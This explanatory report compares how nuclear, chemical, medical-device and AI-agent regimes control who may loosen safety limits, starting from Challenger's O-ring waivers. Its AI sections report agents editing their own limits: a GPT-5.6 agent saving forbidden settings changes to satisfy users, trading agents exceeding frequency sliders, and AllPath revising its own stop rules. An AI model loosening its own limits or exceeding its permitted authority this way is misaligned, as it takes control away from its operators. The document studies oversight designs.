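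A launch constraint was supposed to hold up flights until engineers had solved a problem or could explain why it would not recur. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall centre, imposed this one and also waived it. Technicians tested each joint for leaks with compressed air before launch, and Mulloy believed the damage had occurred because the pressure was too low to reveal a ring that couldn't seal. Marshall therefore doubled the test pressure for the type of joint that had failed, which connects the rocket to its nozzle.

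The remedy, a higher leak-test pressure, had a serious drawback because the test air blew holes in the putty that protected the rings, which let hot gas through. An earlier increase in the pressure had raised the share of flights with damage or gas leakage in the nozzle joints from 12% to 56%, and after the new increase it was 88%. Mulloy also didn't put a constraint on the joints between the rocket's segments, the kind that failed on Challenger, although NASA relied on a similar calculation for them.

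In December 1985, after Marshall asked for old problems to be closed, Thiokol proposed closing the O-ring problem while its engineers were still working on a solution. Mulloy said he rejected the proposal, but staff had already marked the problem as closed by mistake. The launch constraint therefore never came up in the review before Challenger's last flight, and no waiver was needed. The Rogers Commission found that nobody invited a safety representative to the teleconference the night before the launch.

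### Survival as evidence of safety

The traders in earlier sections wanted looser limits after losing money, but NASA loosened its limit after successes. Each time a shuttle came back with damaged O-rings, managers added the damage to the range of experience they considered safe. A rule that narrows a manager's discretion after a loss would not have taken effect during the four years of breaches before NASA lost a shuttle.

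Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared this reasoning to Russian roulette. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last flight without a joint failing completely. That record did not rule out a high risk, because even if each flight had a 12% chance of ending in disaster, the chance of 24 safe returns would have been about 5%. The damage to the joints was also evidence of danger, since the designers had expected none.

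Past flights provided even less evidence about launching on a much colder day. The joints were at 53°F on the coldest earlier launch and at 31°F on Challenger's last flight. Thiokol had tested how quickly the rubber sprang back after being squeezed. At 100°F it stayed in contact with the metal as the gap opened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not recovered after ten minutes.

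Sociologists call this gradual acceptance the normalisation of deviance. Hond's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study of the 'Normalization of Deviance'* (2025) describes it as a process by which departures from a norm become ingrained in an organisation. The term comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) argued that the launch was a disastrous mistake rather than misconduct. She treated rule-breaking as essential to misconduct, according to a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, so she checked whether managers had broken NASA's rules. By that test, a waiver is not a violation if the rules allow it. She also blamed knowledge staying in separate parts of the organisation, according to PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005).

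The main objection to her account is that people knew about the danger. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, the Rogers Commission concluded that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Two Thiokol engineers had plainly not come to see the damage as normal. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly warned the company in writing that a failed joint could kill the crew. Robert Ebeling thought Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the problem.

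I think the objection limits Vaughan's account but doesn't refute it. In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall managers showed NASA headquarters the full history of the damage and still recommended flying. They would hardly have done that to hide the problem, so many of them probably did believe the risk was acceptable. But at least one failure was a breach of the rules. NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and the Rogers Commission found that it had not.

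Mulloy should not have been able to waive his own constraint under either account. He needed somebody who still compared the damage with the original design if he believed the joints were safe, or somebody who could refuse the waiver if he was taking a risk he understood.

### Three ways to divide the authority

The three US regimes set a permitted range for the operator, much like the cap in the delegation model, but they define it differently.

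| | What the operator may change alone | What the regulator must approve first |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant | Equipment, procedures and analyses outside the licence, if the change passes a legal test | Safety settings in the licence, and any change that fails the test |
| Chemical plant | Anything the safety standard otherwise allows, after completing its own written procedure | No individual changes |
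| AI-enabled medical device | Minor changes, and larger ones that an approved plan specifies | Other changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |

### Safety settings in a nuclear licence

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses nuclear plants. Under its regulation 10 CFR 50.36, each reactor's licence includes technical specifications, which set the plant's most important limits.

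Suppose a reactor's licence sets a safety limit of 2,700 pounds per square inch (psi) on the pressure in its cooling system. If the pressure exceeds this limit, the operators must shut the reactor down and may not restart it without the NRC's permission. The licence also requires an automatic shutdown at, say, 2,400 psi, so that the pressure stops rising before it reaches 2,700. Other specifications list equipment that has to be working, such as back-up pumps, and what the operators must do if it isn't.

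The licensee can't change any of these settings on its own. It has to apply for a licence amendment under section 50.90 and justify the new value, and the public can normally comment and request a hearing. An increase from 2,400 to 2,410 psi needs an amendment even if it is harmless.

Most of a plant's equipment and procedures are described in a longer document, the safety analysis report. Under section 50.59 the plant may depart from this description without prior approval unless the change would do one of the following:

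- increase the likelihood or the consequences of a known type of accident or equipment malfunction by more than a minimal amount;
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a different result;
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material;
- depart from the method of analysis that the report uses to show that the plant is safe.

For example, the report might describe a back-up pump that starts within 10 seconds, and the plant might want to install one that takes 12. If the safety analysis already allows 15 seconds and the new pump is as reliable as the old one, the change may well pass. The plant must then write down its reasoning and, at least every two years, send the NRC a summary of such changes.

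Some limits depend on the fuel in the reactor, so they change every time the plant refuels. Since 1988 the NRC has let plants keep these limits in a separate report, while the licence lists the approved methods for calculating them. The plant can then update the limits without a licence amendment as long as it uses those methods. EU law gives clearing houses similar freedom to change the parameters of an approved margin model.

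The restriction on methods closes the kind of loophole that JPMorgan's traders benefited from in 2012, when a new model halved their measured risk. Suppose a plant's old method predicts a peak pressure of 2,650 psi in an accident. The plant then modifies a valve and switches to a new method, which predicts 2,600 psi. If the old method predicts 2,720 psi with the modified valve, the modification has made the plant less safe, but the change of method makes it look like an improvement.

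NRC staff concluded in 1997 that an operator had to settle the question by analysing the plant before and after the change with the same valid method, not by comparing results from two different methods. When the NRC rewrote section 50.59 in 1999, it deliberately left operators little freedom to adopt methods that give less cautious results.

### The changes proposed in 2026

In July 2026 the NRC proposed relaxing section 50.59 in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, following President Trump's May 2025 order for a wholesale revision of the agency's regulations. One part of the proposal would let a plant show that a change increases risk only minimally by using a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that estimates how often combinations of failures would damage the reactor core or cause a large early release of radioactivity. The NRC would need to have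 already accepted the model for another use, and the model would have to cover the proposed change. The plant would also have to preserve its safety margins and independent layers of protection.

Another part would let a plant change its methods of analysis without asking the NRC each time. The NRC would first approve the plant's programme for checking that its software solves the equations correctly and that the results match real measurements, and for estimating how large the remaining errors might be. The plant could then adopt any method that met the programme's criteria.

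The NRC argues that the present rule discourages plants from using better tools, because a more accurate method usually requires an amendment. It also expects operating data from new types of reactor to improve their safety analyses. These are good reasons, but the NRC would no longer see each new method before the plant relied on it, and internal review can miss faults, as it did with JPMorgan's model. The proposal partly guards against this by requiring separate approval of the programme for each method of analysis it covers, because no general procedure would suit them all.

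The proposal still lets many small changes add up, which is an older weakness of section 50.59. Suppose a plant makes 20 changes, each raising the chance of an accident by 2% and passing as minimal. Together they raise it by 49%. The plant compares each change with its updated safety report, which already includes the earlier changes. NASA's limit on O-ring damage drifted in much the same way. Comparing the total risk with the risk at licensing would reveal the drift.

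The NRC took comments on the proposal until 31 August 2026, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reports that the first major reactor rule the NRC completed under the president's order covered data from government demonstration reactors. The changes to section 50.59 described here are therefore still proposals.

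A final NRC rule published on 3 November 2026 changes how the agency hears objections to licence amendments. Contested amendments will generally follow a 12-month schedule, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*. Amendments based on standard changes to technical specifications that the NRC has already approved will go through a simpler process. The new procedures apply to cases announced from 3 December 2026.

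### Departing from the licence in an emergency

A plant can't apply for an amendment in the middle of an accident, so Section 50.54(x) lets it take reasonable action that departs from its licence. The action must be immediately needed to protect public health and safety, with no adequate alternative within the licence immediately apparent. A licensed senior operator must approve the action first, and the plant must tell the NRC as soon as practical, and within an hour at the latest.

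Suppose the licence requires a valve to stay closed while the reactor is running, but opening it is the only quick way to get cooling water to the core. The senior operator may open it for that purpose, but not to avoid an expensive shutdown, because that would protect the company's income rather than the public.

This makes the exception much harder to abuse than a general one for urgent cases. A bank could similarly let a desk exceed an order limit in an emergency only for trades that reduce the desk's risk. Someone would still have to judge whether a trade reduced risk, and in 2012 JPMorgan's traders described some of their new positions as offsetting the old ones.

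### Management of change at chemical plants

Chemical plants have much more freedom. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires plants with large amounts of dangerous chemicals to have a written procedure for managing changes. The requirement, paragraph (l) of standard 1910.119, dates from 1992. It covers changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, but not replacing a part with one that meets the same specification. Under OSHA's guidance, changes to alarms and automatic shutdowns count as changes to equipment.

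Suppose a cooler needs repairs, and until they are finished the plant wants to raise a temperature alarm from 180 to 190 degrees. Before it does so, its procedure must address:

- the technical basis, for example why the reactor is still safe at 190 degrees;
- the effect on safety and health, including how much less time the operators would have to respond;
- any changes to the operating instructions;
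- how long the change is needed, perhaps seven days;
- who has to authorise it.

The plant must also inform and train the workers whose jobs the change affects before they start up the process with the new setting.

OSHA's guidance recommends setting and monitoring a time limit for temporary changes, because they otherwise tend to become permanent, and then returning the equipment to its original condition. OSHA's standard sets no maximum period, so a plant could allow a year for a repair that takes a week. It also doesn't require the person who authorises the change to be independent of the managers who want it. In 2013, after an explosion at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, OSHA asked for views on updating the whole standard.

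An explosion at the Williams Olefins plant in Geismar, Louisiana, shows how a change can make a limit ineffective without altering it. The plant had two heat exchangers that boiled liquid propane. In 2001 it fitted valves to let workers isolate one exchanger for cleaning while the other kept running. Closing the valves also cut off the isolated exchanger from the device that released excess pressure.

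On 13 June 2013 hot water entered the idle exchanger, which contained liquid propane. The propane heated up and expanded, and the exchanger burst because the pressure had no way out. The explosion and fire killed two workers. The US Chemical Safety Board reported in 2016 that the company had failed to properly review the new valves and the procedures it relied on to keep them in the right position.

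Nobody had raised the exchanger's pressure limit, and the relief device was still there, but the valves kept it from relieving high pressure. OSHA's standard covered the valves because it applies to equipment as well as settings, but the company's review missed the danger.

### Plans for changing a medical device

A manufacturer of medical devices must normally file a new submission with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for software that learns from data, because the manufacturer may want to update it often. In 2022 Congress confirmed the FDA's power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission.

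The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan has three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second is a protocol for making them, which covers the data, any retraining, the tests the new version must pass and how it will be delivered to users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol deals with the risks.

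Suppose a hospital program scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from 0 to 100 and alerts a nurse when the score reaches 60. Nurses complain about false alerts. Raising the threshold would reduce them, but the program would also miss more patients with sepsis, so a higher threshold is looser here.

The plan might allow any threshold from 50 to 65. It might permit an increase only if, in a test on new patient records, false alerts fall by at least a quarter and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of sepsis cases caught is at least 80%. The manufacturer tests a threshold of 64 on 4,000 patients, of whom 400 have sepsis.

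| | Threshold of 60 | Threshold of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases caught, out of 400 | 360 (90%) | 344 (86%) |
| False alerts among the other 3,600 patients | 720 | 480 |

False alerts fall by a third. The confidence interval around 86% runs from about 83% to 89%, so the change meets both conditions and the manufacturer may release it. With only 100 sepsis cases, the interval would run from about 79% to 93%, and the same 86% result would fail. A threshold of 68 would need a new submission even if it met both conditions, because it is outside the range the FDA approved. Using the program on children would also need a new submission if the FDA had approved it only for adults.

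The new threshold misses 16 more of the 400 sepsis cases. These misses still occur under the plan, but the FDA has considered them in advance, without pressure from nurses' complaints. In the third part of the plan, the manufacturer might argue that nurses respond faster when they get fewer false alerts. It might also commit to going back to 60 if hospitals report too many missed cases.

The manufacturer still runs the test itself, so it could repeat the test until it gets a pass. If the true share of cases caught were exactly 80%, a single test would pass about 2.5% of the time. Ten tests on different groups of patients would give about a 22% chance of at least one pass. The plan should therefore limit how often the manufacturer may repeat a test and require it to keep the failed results.

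US law also guards against gradual drift. Many manufacturers get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a change control plan, the FDA must compare the new device with the version of the older one that the agency reviewed, before any changes were made under the plan. A competitor therefore can't use the threshold of 64 to justify a slightly higher one. The plan's range of 50 to 65 also prevents drift because it sets fixed outer limits, like those a lending protocol needs.

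### Whether the procedures reduce accidents

No published study seems to have compared accident rates at otherwise similar plants with and without these procedures. The procedures probably help, since they require somebody to think about a change before making it, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

For nuclear plants, it would be hard to tell from accident records whether a rule had changed the risk. The US has about 95 power reactors. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year, the country would expect one such accident in about 105 years. A rule that halved or doubled the risk might have no visible effect for decades. The NRC therefore has to rely on calculated risk, which is only as accurate as the models used to calculate it.

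Chemical accidents are more common, but accident reports alone still can't show how much a bad review raises the risk of an accident. Suppose investigators find that plants had badly reviewed 70 out of 100 changes that led to accidents. If plants also review 70% of their harmless changes badly, a badly reviewed change is no more likely to lead to an accident than a well-reviewed one. If they review only 20% of harmless changes badly, a badly reviewed change is about nine times as likely to lead to one. The accident reports would look the same in both cases, because they leave out the changes that caused no harm.

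NASA and Thiokol made this mistake on the night before Challenger's last launch. The managers looked at the temperatures of only the flights with damaged O-rings and saw no pattern, since damage had occurred on both cold and warm days. According to the Rogers Commission, all four flights at 63°F or below had damage or signs of overheating in the joints between the rocket's segments, compared with three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven affected would have been about 1 in 300.

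An accident investigation can establish how a particular change caused harm. At Geismar, a working connection to the relief device would have let the pressure escape. It is harder to know whether a better procedure would have led the company to provide that connection, because a reviewer can complete every item on a form and still overlook the hazard.

Researchers would learn more from records of all changes, including the harmless ones. Nuclear plants already send the NRC summaries of the changes they make under section 50.59, and device makers could keep similar records of each change they make under an approved plan. Researchers could then check whether changes reviewed more fully led to fewer failures. They would have to account for how dangerous each change was, because plants probably review their most dangerous changes most carefully, which could make careful review look harmful.

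## Limits an AI agent may tighten but not loosen

An AI agent that trades or makes payments may need a stricter limit within seconds, long before anyone can approve one. Under a one-way rule, the agent or software that supervises it may tighten a limit at any time, but only a person may loosen it. British gambling sites treat deposit limits similarly, applying reductions at once and delaying increases.

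The rule stops the agent from loosening a limit whether it is chasing losses, following a badly written profit target or responding to a misleading message. But the agent also has to wait for a person when there is a good reason to loosen the limit. If the agent can only tighten the limit in the meantime, the limit can end up far too tight.

### The formal rule

Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, write the rule as a set of permitted choices. If *u* is the list of current settings, the controller that supervises the agent must choose either

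a new list *u*′ with *u*′ ≤ *u*, or STOP.

Their design, RiskGate, has four such settings. Two limit how far the agent's transactions and its use of tools may drift from normal, one limits how much the rate of blocking may differ between groups of customers, and one limits instability in the system's learning. Lower numbers are stricter. The inequality applies to each setting separately, so the controller can't loosen one in exchange for tightening another. Each setting also has a floor. If the agent is about to breach a limit and the controller would have to lower a setting below its floor to prevent it, the controller stops the agent and a person takes over. An operator also has to step in if the settings have become too tight.

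The main argument for the rule is that a looser limit can make a drifting agent look healthy. RiskGate measures health by how much of the limit is unused. If drift is 0.08 and the limit is 0.10, 20% is unused. Raising the limit to 0.16 increases that to 50%, although the agent behaves as before. An attacker who could get the controller to raise the limit would hide the drift.

Marín and Chaudhary prove that the controller always has a permitted action, and that the system can always remain either within its limits or stopped. This follows almost immediately from making STOP available everywhere, and they call the theorem "deliberately weak". The theorem doesn't show that the agent can keep working. That would require tightening to reduce drift faster than outside events increase it, which they assume. They measured no detection rates or false alarms, and their worked examples use invented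 numbers.

The design also includes a separate learning routine that chooses drift thresholds from a short list by trial and error. Marín and Chaudhary describe it as a slow way to relax settings that are too tight. If the routine can pick a higher threshold, it can loosen a limit without a person, which seems to conflict with their claim that the system can never weaken its own defences. The routine also counts a false alarm as twice as bad as a missed anomaly, which favours looser thresholds.

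A milder version of the rule applies within a single decision. RiskGate runs several checks on each action, and if one check blocks the action, no later check can release it. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) proposes the same principle, and *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) applies it to delegation, so that an agent can pass on only permissions it already has. This version has little downside because a blocked action has no effect on the next decision, whereas under the one-way rule every tightening stays in force until a person reverses it.

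### How false alarms add up

Suppose a controller gives every action a risk score and blocks any action that scores above 3. The agent does nothing dangerous, and its scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The controller treats each blocked action as a warning sign and cuts the limit by 20%.

| False alarms so far | Limit | Share of harmless actions blocked |
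|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1 in 741 |
| 1 | 2.40 | 1 in 122 |
| 2 | 1.92 | 1 in 36 |
| 3 | 1.54 | 1 in 16 |
| 4 | 1.23 | 1 in 9 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 1 in 6 |

The first false alarm comes after about 740 actions on average, and the next four come within about 185 more. A task that needs ten actions in a row to pass succeeds 99% of the time at the start, 17% of the time after five false alarms, and about 3% of the time after eight. Marín and Chaudhary describe a similar loop that their one-way controller can't reverse, in which strict thresholds lead to more blocks and the blocks then count as evidence for strict thresholds.

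A floor of 2.4 would stop the decline after one false alarm. But under their rule the controller may stop the agent at the next false alarm, which ends the work sooner. Each tightening could instead expire after a day or a week, with the limit returning at most to the level a person last approved. The strict rule forbids this automatic reversal, and an attacker could wait for it. I would still accept that risk for limits that produce many false alarms, because an operator who has to reset a limit every day will probably stop checking why it fell.

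Before resetting a limit, the operator needs to know which one is blocking the work. *TradeGauntlet* (2026) gave two Claude models legitimate trading tasks in 12-minute sessions. One model had 89 orders rejected while it was quoting prices to buyers and sellers. A restriction on quoting at several price levels caused 63 of the rejections, and the aggregate cap caused only 9. Raising the aggregate cap would therefore have restored little of the lost work.

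### A trading agent that revised its own strategies

*AllPath* (Zhang and Li, 2026) gives an unusually detailed record of an agent changing its own rules. AllPath is a personal trading agent that uses a paper account, with live market prices but pretend money. Each strategy is a file containing the reasons for a position and the rules for buying and selling. Every night a language model reviews the day and may propose changes to these files.

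| What can change | Who may change it |
|---|---|
| Reasons and trading rules, including the prices at which to sell after a fall | The agent, with or without approval depending on the period |
| Whether a strategy's orders need a person's approval | The operator |
| Whether the system monitors a strategy | The operator |
| Caps on order value, daily trades and option exposure | The operator |

AllPath's agent can't change the outer limits, but it can tighten or loosen its trading rules within them, so AllPath doesn't follow a one-way rule throughout.

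From 11 to 27 August 2026, every proposal from the nightly review needed the operator's approval. The operator approved four of the six proposals and refused two. Both refused proposals would have added purchases near the current price after a rise, and one would also have raised the caps on a position's share of the portfolio. Both had passed every automatic check, but the operator refused them in the belief that chip shares move in cycles and the price would come back down. The median decision took 8.8 hours, and the longest took more than three days, over a weekend.

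For the next five weeks the agent's revisions took effect automatically, usually within two minutes. Of the 56 revisions, 32 affected the paper account and 24 a second account that mirrored the operator's real holdings but never sent orders. The automatic checks rejected none. They tested whether the file had changed since the agent read it, whether the version number had gone up and whether the frozen fields were intact, but not whether a revision permitted more risk.

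Four changes to stop levels, the prices at which the agent sells to limit a loss, moved the stop closer to the market, and five moved it further away. A one-way rule would have sent those five to the operator, about one a week, which is a light load. The full number of requests could have been much higher, though, because the revisions also changed dozens of other conditions that Zhang and Li don't classify by direction.

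The agent also added 19 rules during this period, and the operator later removed 11 of them, a median of eight days and at most 17 days after they were added. Four of the 11 were a single exit rule that the agent had added to four strategies on 31 August and the operator removed from all four on 8 September, so the removals reflect at most eight separate decisions. A removal does not prove that a rule was bad, since the operator may have been reorganising a strategy. When the agent changed an existing condition, the operator never restored the earlier value. The record shows that the operator continued to review rules after approval ended, but about a week after the agent added them, while they were already in force.

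A drawdown breaker was meant to limit the damage. If the account fell by more than a set percentage from its peak, revisions would again need approval until a person reset the breaker. The system could therefore reduce the agent's authority but not restore it. The breaker never tripped, so the deployment didn't test whether it would have helped. It would also have reacted only after the account had lost money, however risky the new rules were.

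The record can't show which arrangement is safer, and Zhang and Li don't claim otherwise. The only operator was also an author, no money was at stake, and the two periods came one after the other in different markets. In the second period, revisions from the operator's own chats with the agent still needed approval, and the operator approved 53 of 57. These are a poor comparison group because the operator took part in those chats.

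### Keeping the limit out of the agent's reach

Freezing a limit works only if something other than the model enforces it. Hossain and Mahmud (2026), in *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, tested this on an agent with a tool for changing its own settings. In one request, the owner wants to reach the agent from a laptop on the same wifi network. The quickest way is for the agent to open itself to other machines on the network, which changes one of its limits.

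With no protection, a version of GPT-5.6 saved a forbidden change in 25 of 72 cases. In 17 of these, the user had directly asked for the change, and every request gave the agent permission to change its settings. The result shows how readily the model loosened its limits to satisfy a user, and isn't evidence of a tendency to seek more freedom for its own sake.

Written prohibitions worked only when their wording matched the request. A prompt that named the six protected settings stopped all the direct requests. But when users described only what they wanted to achieve, the model saved a forbidden change in 10 of 36 cases, compared with 8 of 36 without the prompt. A prompt that described the forbidden effects stopped these indirect requests but not the direct ones. A check inside the settings tool stopped both kinds, blocking all 65 forbidden changes that two models attempted across 167 cases.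 The check covers only changes made through that tool, so the agent must have no other way to edit the settings file.

The check blocks all changes to five of the six settings because the software can't always determine whether a change narrows or widens a setting. A $50 spending cap is plainly tighter than a $100 one, but if an agent replaces one person on its list of permitted contacts with another, the list becomes neither narrower nor wider. Freezing the settings avoids this problem, but it also prevents an agent from removing a contact it finds suspicious. Hossain and Mahmud accept this drawback and require the owner to edit the file directly.

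Deployed trading agents also show the difference between a setting and an instruction. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* compares two systems with similar sliders for trading frequency, which owners of either system could reasonably have taken as a limit. In one, the slider kept trading frequency within bounds even when the owner's written strategy called for more. In the other, agents routinely traded far more often than the slider specified if the written strategy called for it.

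The first of those systems ran 3,505 accounts with real cryptocurrency. According to *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026), the owners could change settings, pause the agent or order an emergency sale. In the second system, the developers tried making agents calculate how far the price could move before the exchange forcibly closed a position. Agents stated this distance in 45% of the turns when they opened positions, but took positions of the same size. Forced closures were more common when agents had stated the distance (5.8%) than when they had not (1.2%), probably because agents planning aggressive trades stated it more often.

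Such limits are hard for outsiders to evaluate when developers describe them vaguely. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) found that research on trading agents often mentions position limits and emergency stops but rarely gives enough detail to reproduce them.

### When a tighter limit does harm

Marín and Chaudhary argue that the harm from too much restriction can be reversed, while too little restriction can cause permanent harm. This is often true for payments, because a person can approve a blocked transfer later, but not for a trader trying to get out of a falling position. If a limit blocks a sale at $100 and the price drops to $80, approving the sale later can't recover the lost $20.

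Suppose an agent holds $30,000 of shares and may place five orders a day, each worth up to $10,000. It can sell everything in three orders. After an alarm, the controller cuts the order cap to $2,000. Selling now takes 15 orders spread over three days, so the tighter cap keeps the agent exposed for longer to the risk that set off the alarm.

AllPath avoids part of this problem by never applying its value caps to orders that close option positions. Its cap on the number of trades per day still applies to them, so that cap could block a close on a busy day. A missing software component, rather than a cap, once blocked closes for two and a half hours. The system had already sold the shares that went with the options, so it was left with half of a position it meant to close.

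A general exemption for orders that reduce risk needs a careful definition. An agent with 300 shares that sells 200 reduces its position, but selling 400 would leave it with a bet that the price will fall. Closing a position can also increase risk. A put option gives its owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price, so selling the option while keeping the shares removes protection against a fall. An exemption for every order that closes a position would allow that sale. To prevent this, the system would have to compare the whole portfolio's risk before and after the order, and the result would depend on the risk model.

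Stopping the agent raises the same problem, since it may still have open positions. The operator should decide in advance whether stopping it cancels pending orders, sells the positions or leaves them alone, and who watches them afterwards. In AllPath, ordinary code checks the stop levels without the language model, so the checks can continue while the model is off.

Frozen settings can also preserve a mistake. For several days, AllPath's four live strategies had the status "draft", so the system wasn't monitoring them and their stops were inactive. The agent had no authority to change a strategy's status, and the web pages showed nothing wrong. The operator eventually found the problem by hand. AllPath now marks every unmonitored strategy with a permanent warning, which makes a person more likely to notice the problem and gives the agent no more authority.

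### Keeping the limit and changing the measure

A rule that only lets numbers fall can still allow more risk if the agent can change what the numbers measure. Suppose a strategy keeps a position below 20% of the portfolio, and the agent changes this to keep each day's purchases below 10%. The number has halved, but the agent could now build a position of nearly 50% in five days.

One AllPath strategy capped a position's weight at 12, meaning 12%. The system measured weights as fractions, so the cap was actually 1,200% and could never restrict a position. The agent found the error during its first revision and proposed caps of 0.16 and 0.2, which the operator approved. The power to edit rules made this strategy safer, but an agent with the same power could also loosen a limit by mistake.

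Changing the weights in a combined score can have the same effect. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) proposes a score for deciding whether a bank should automate a job. It combines lost expertise (weighted 0.30), reduced resilience (0.25), regulatory exposure (0.30) and damaged trust (0.15). A total of 0.60 or more requires human supervision. A job that scores 0.69, 0.55, 0.69 and 0.40 on these factors gets a total of 0.61, but with equal weights it would get 0.58 and need no supervision. The protocol therefore requires signed approval for changes to the weights and inputs as well as to the thresholds. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues have not yet validated it against real outcomes, but the approval requirement would suit an agent's limits too.

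RiskGate's one-way rule doesn't cover everything that affects its measurements. The system learns normal behaviour from past operations, so it could come to treat slow drift as normal, as happened with the worn bearing. An agent can also stay under a limit by splitting an action into smaller ones. In one of Marín and Chaudhary's worked examples, transfers of $5,000 or more need a second approval, and someone sends five transfers of $4,800. The drift measure barely changes, but a separate check that adds up transfers to the same destination blocks the fifth.

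Some designs test an agent's proposed changes before they take effect. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes fixing the pass criteria before the test, so that an agent can't choose the measure after seeing the results. An update must improve at least one target by a set amount, and no protected ability may get worse by more than a set tolerance. The update must also pass every mandatory check, such as a spending limit, however well it scores elsewhere. But if each update is allowed to lower a protected score by one percentage point, ten updates could lower it by ten.

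*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) addresses this build-up by retesting all accepted changes together. In its experiments, changes that fixed one problem caused failures elsewhere often enough to affect which changes the system accepted. The agent must also be unable to change the tests. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), fixed code checks can reject an edit even if a language model auditor approves it.

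A one-way rule could cover measurements if the system used the higher of the old and new readings until a person approved the new measure. Under this rule, JPMorgan's change of model in January 2012 would not have ended the breach. However, until someone reviews the new measure, the system has to run both, and an old measure that overstates risk keeps blocking good trades.

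## Public notice and outside review of AI developers' thresholds

The companies that build the most capable AI models decide for themselves how dangerous a model may become before it needs stronger safeguards. The company that takes the risk and earns money from releasing the model therefore also sets the limit. It can loosen that limit without a regulator's approval, whereas a nuclear plant operator needs the NRC's approval before loosening the safety settings in its licence. Outsiders mostly have to rely on public notice of changes and on reviewers to whom the company gives access.

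### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Most of these companies' thresholds are capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. A risk threshold instead limits how likely and how severe the resulting harm may be.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains several capability thresholds. A model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it meaningfully helps a novice with only basic relevant training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have security controls in place while developing the model and safeguards against misuse before releasing it.

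A risk threshold for the same danger might say that a model may raise the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack by at most 0.1 percentage points. Suppose 20 people a year try to carry one out, and an unguarded model raises each person's chance of success by one percentage point. The model then raises the yearly chance of an attack by about 18 percentage points. To meet the threshold, safeguards would have to stop about 199 of every 200 attempts. If 200 people try instead of 20, safeguards would have to stop 1,999 of every 2,000.

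Koessler and colleagues recommended in 2024 that companies not let risk thresholds alone determine their decisions, because nobody knows whether the right number is 20 or 200. They suggested using risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, then relying mainly on those. They argued that risk thresholds, unlike capability thresholds, make it harder for a company to talk itself into accepting more risk and don't lock in particular safety measures too early, since any measure that keeps the risk low enough will do.

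Experience since then suggests that capability thresholds are hard to apply too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a post about the company's rewritten safety policy, reports that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than the company expected. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were still ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

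Anthropic met the same problem with its threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026 it decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling out a crossing with confidence was becoming difficult and required judgements "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

An ambiguous threshold gives power to whoever interprets it. If the evidence could place a model just below or just above the threshold, the company can choose the lower reading and avoid the required safeguards without changing its policy. Anthropic says it has taken the cautious reading in such cases and applied the safeguards.

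### Who may change the policy

Anthropic and OpenAI both describe how they make decisions about their risk thresholds. Google DeepMind adopted a broadly similar framework within months of Anthropic publishing its first policy in September 2023.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes or recommends a change | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders |
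| Who approves it | The board | OpenAI's leadership |
| Who else takes part | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the board consults | The board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees the decisions |
| What the company publishes | The new version and a list of changes | The new version and a list of changes |

The Responsible Scaling Officer is the staff member in charge of carrying out Anthropic's policy. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust help choose the company's directors.

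At Anthropic, different people propose and approve changes. At OpenAI, leaders recommend changes to other leaders, and the directors oversee the result. Neither company needs outside consent to make a change.

Neither company has to wait between announcing a new threshold and applying it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so outsiders may learn of a looser threshold on the day it starts to apply. By contrast, a British gambler who asks for a higher deposit limit has to wait at least 24 hours before it takes effect.

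### What Anthropic's list of changes reveals

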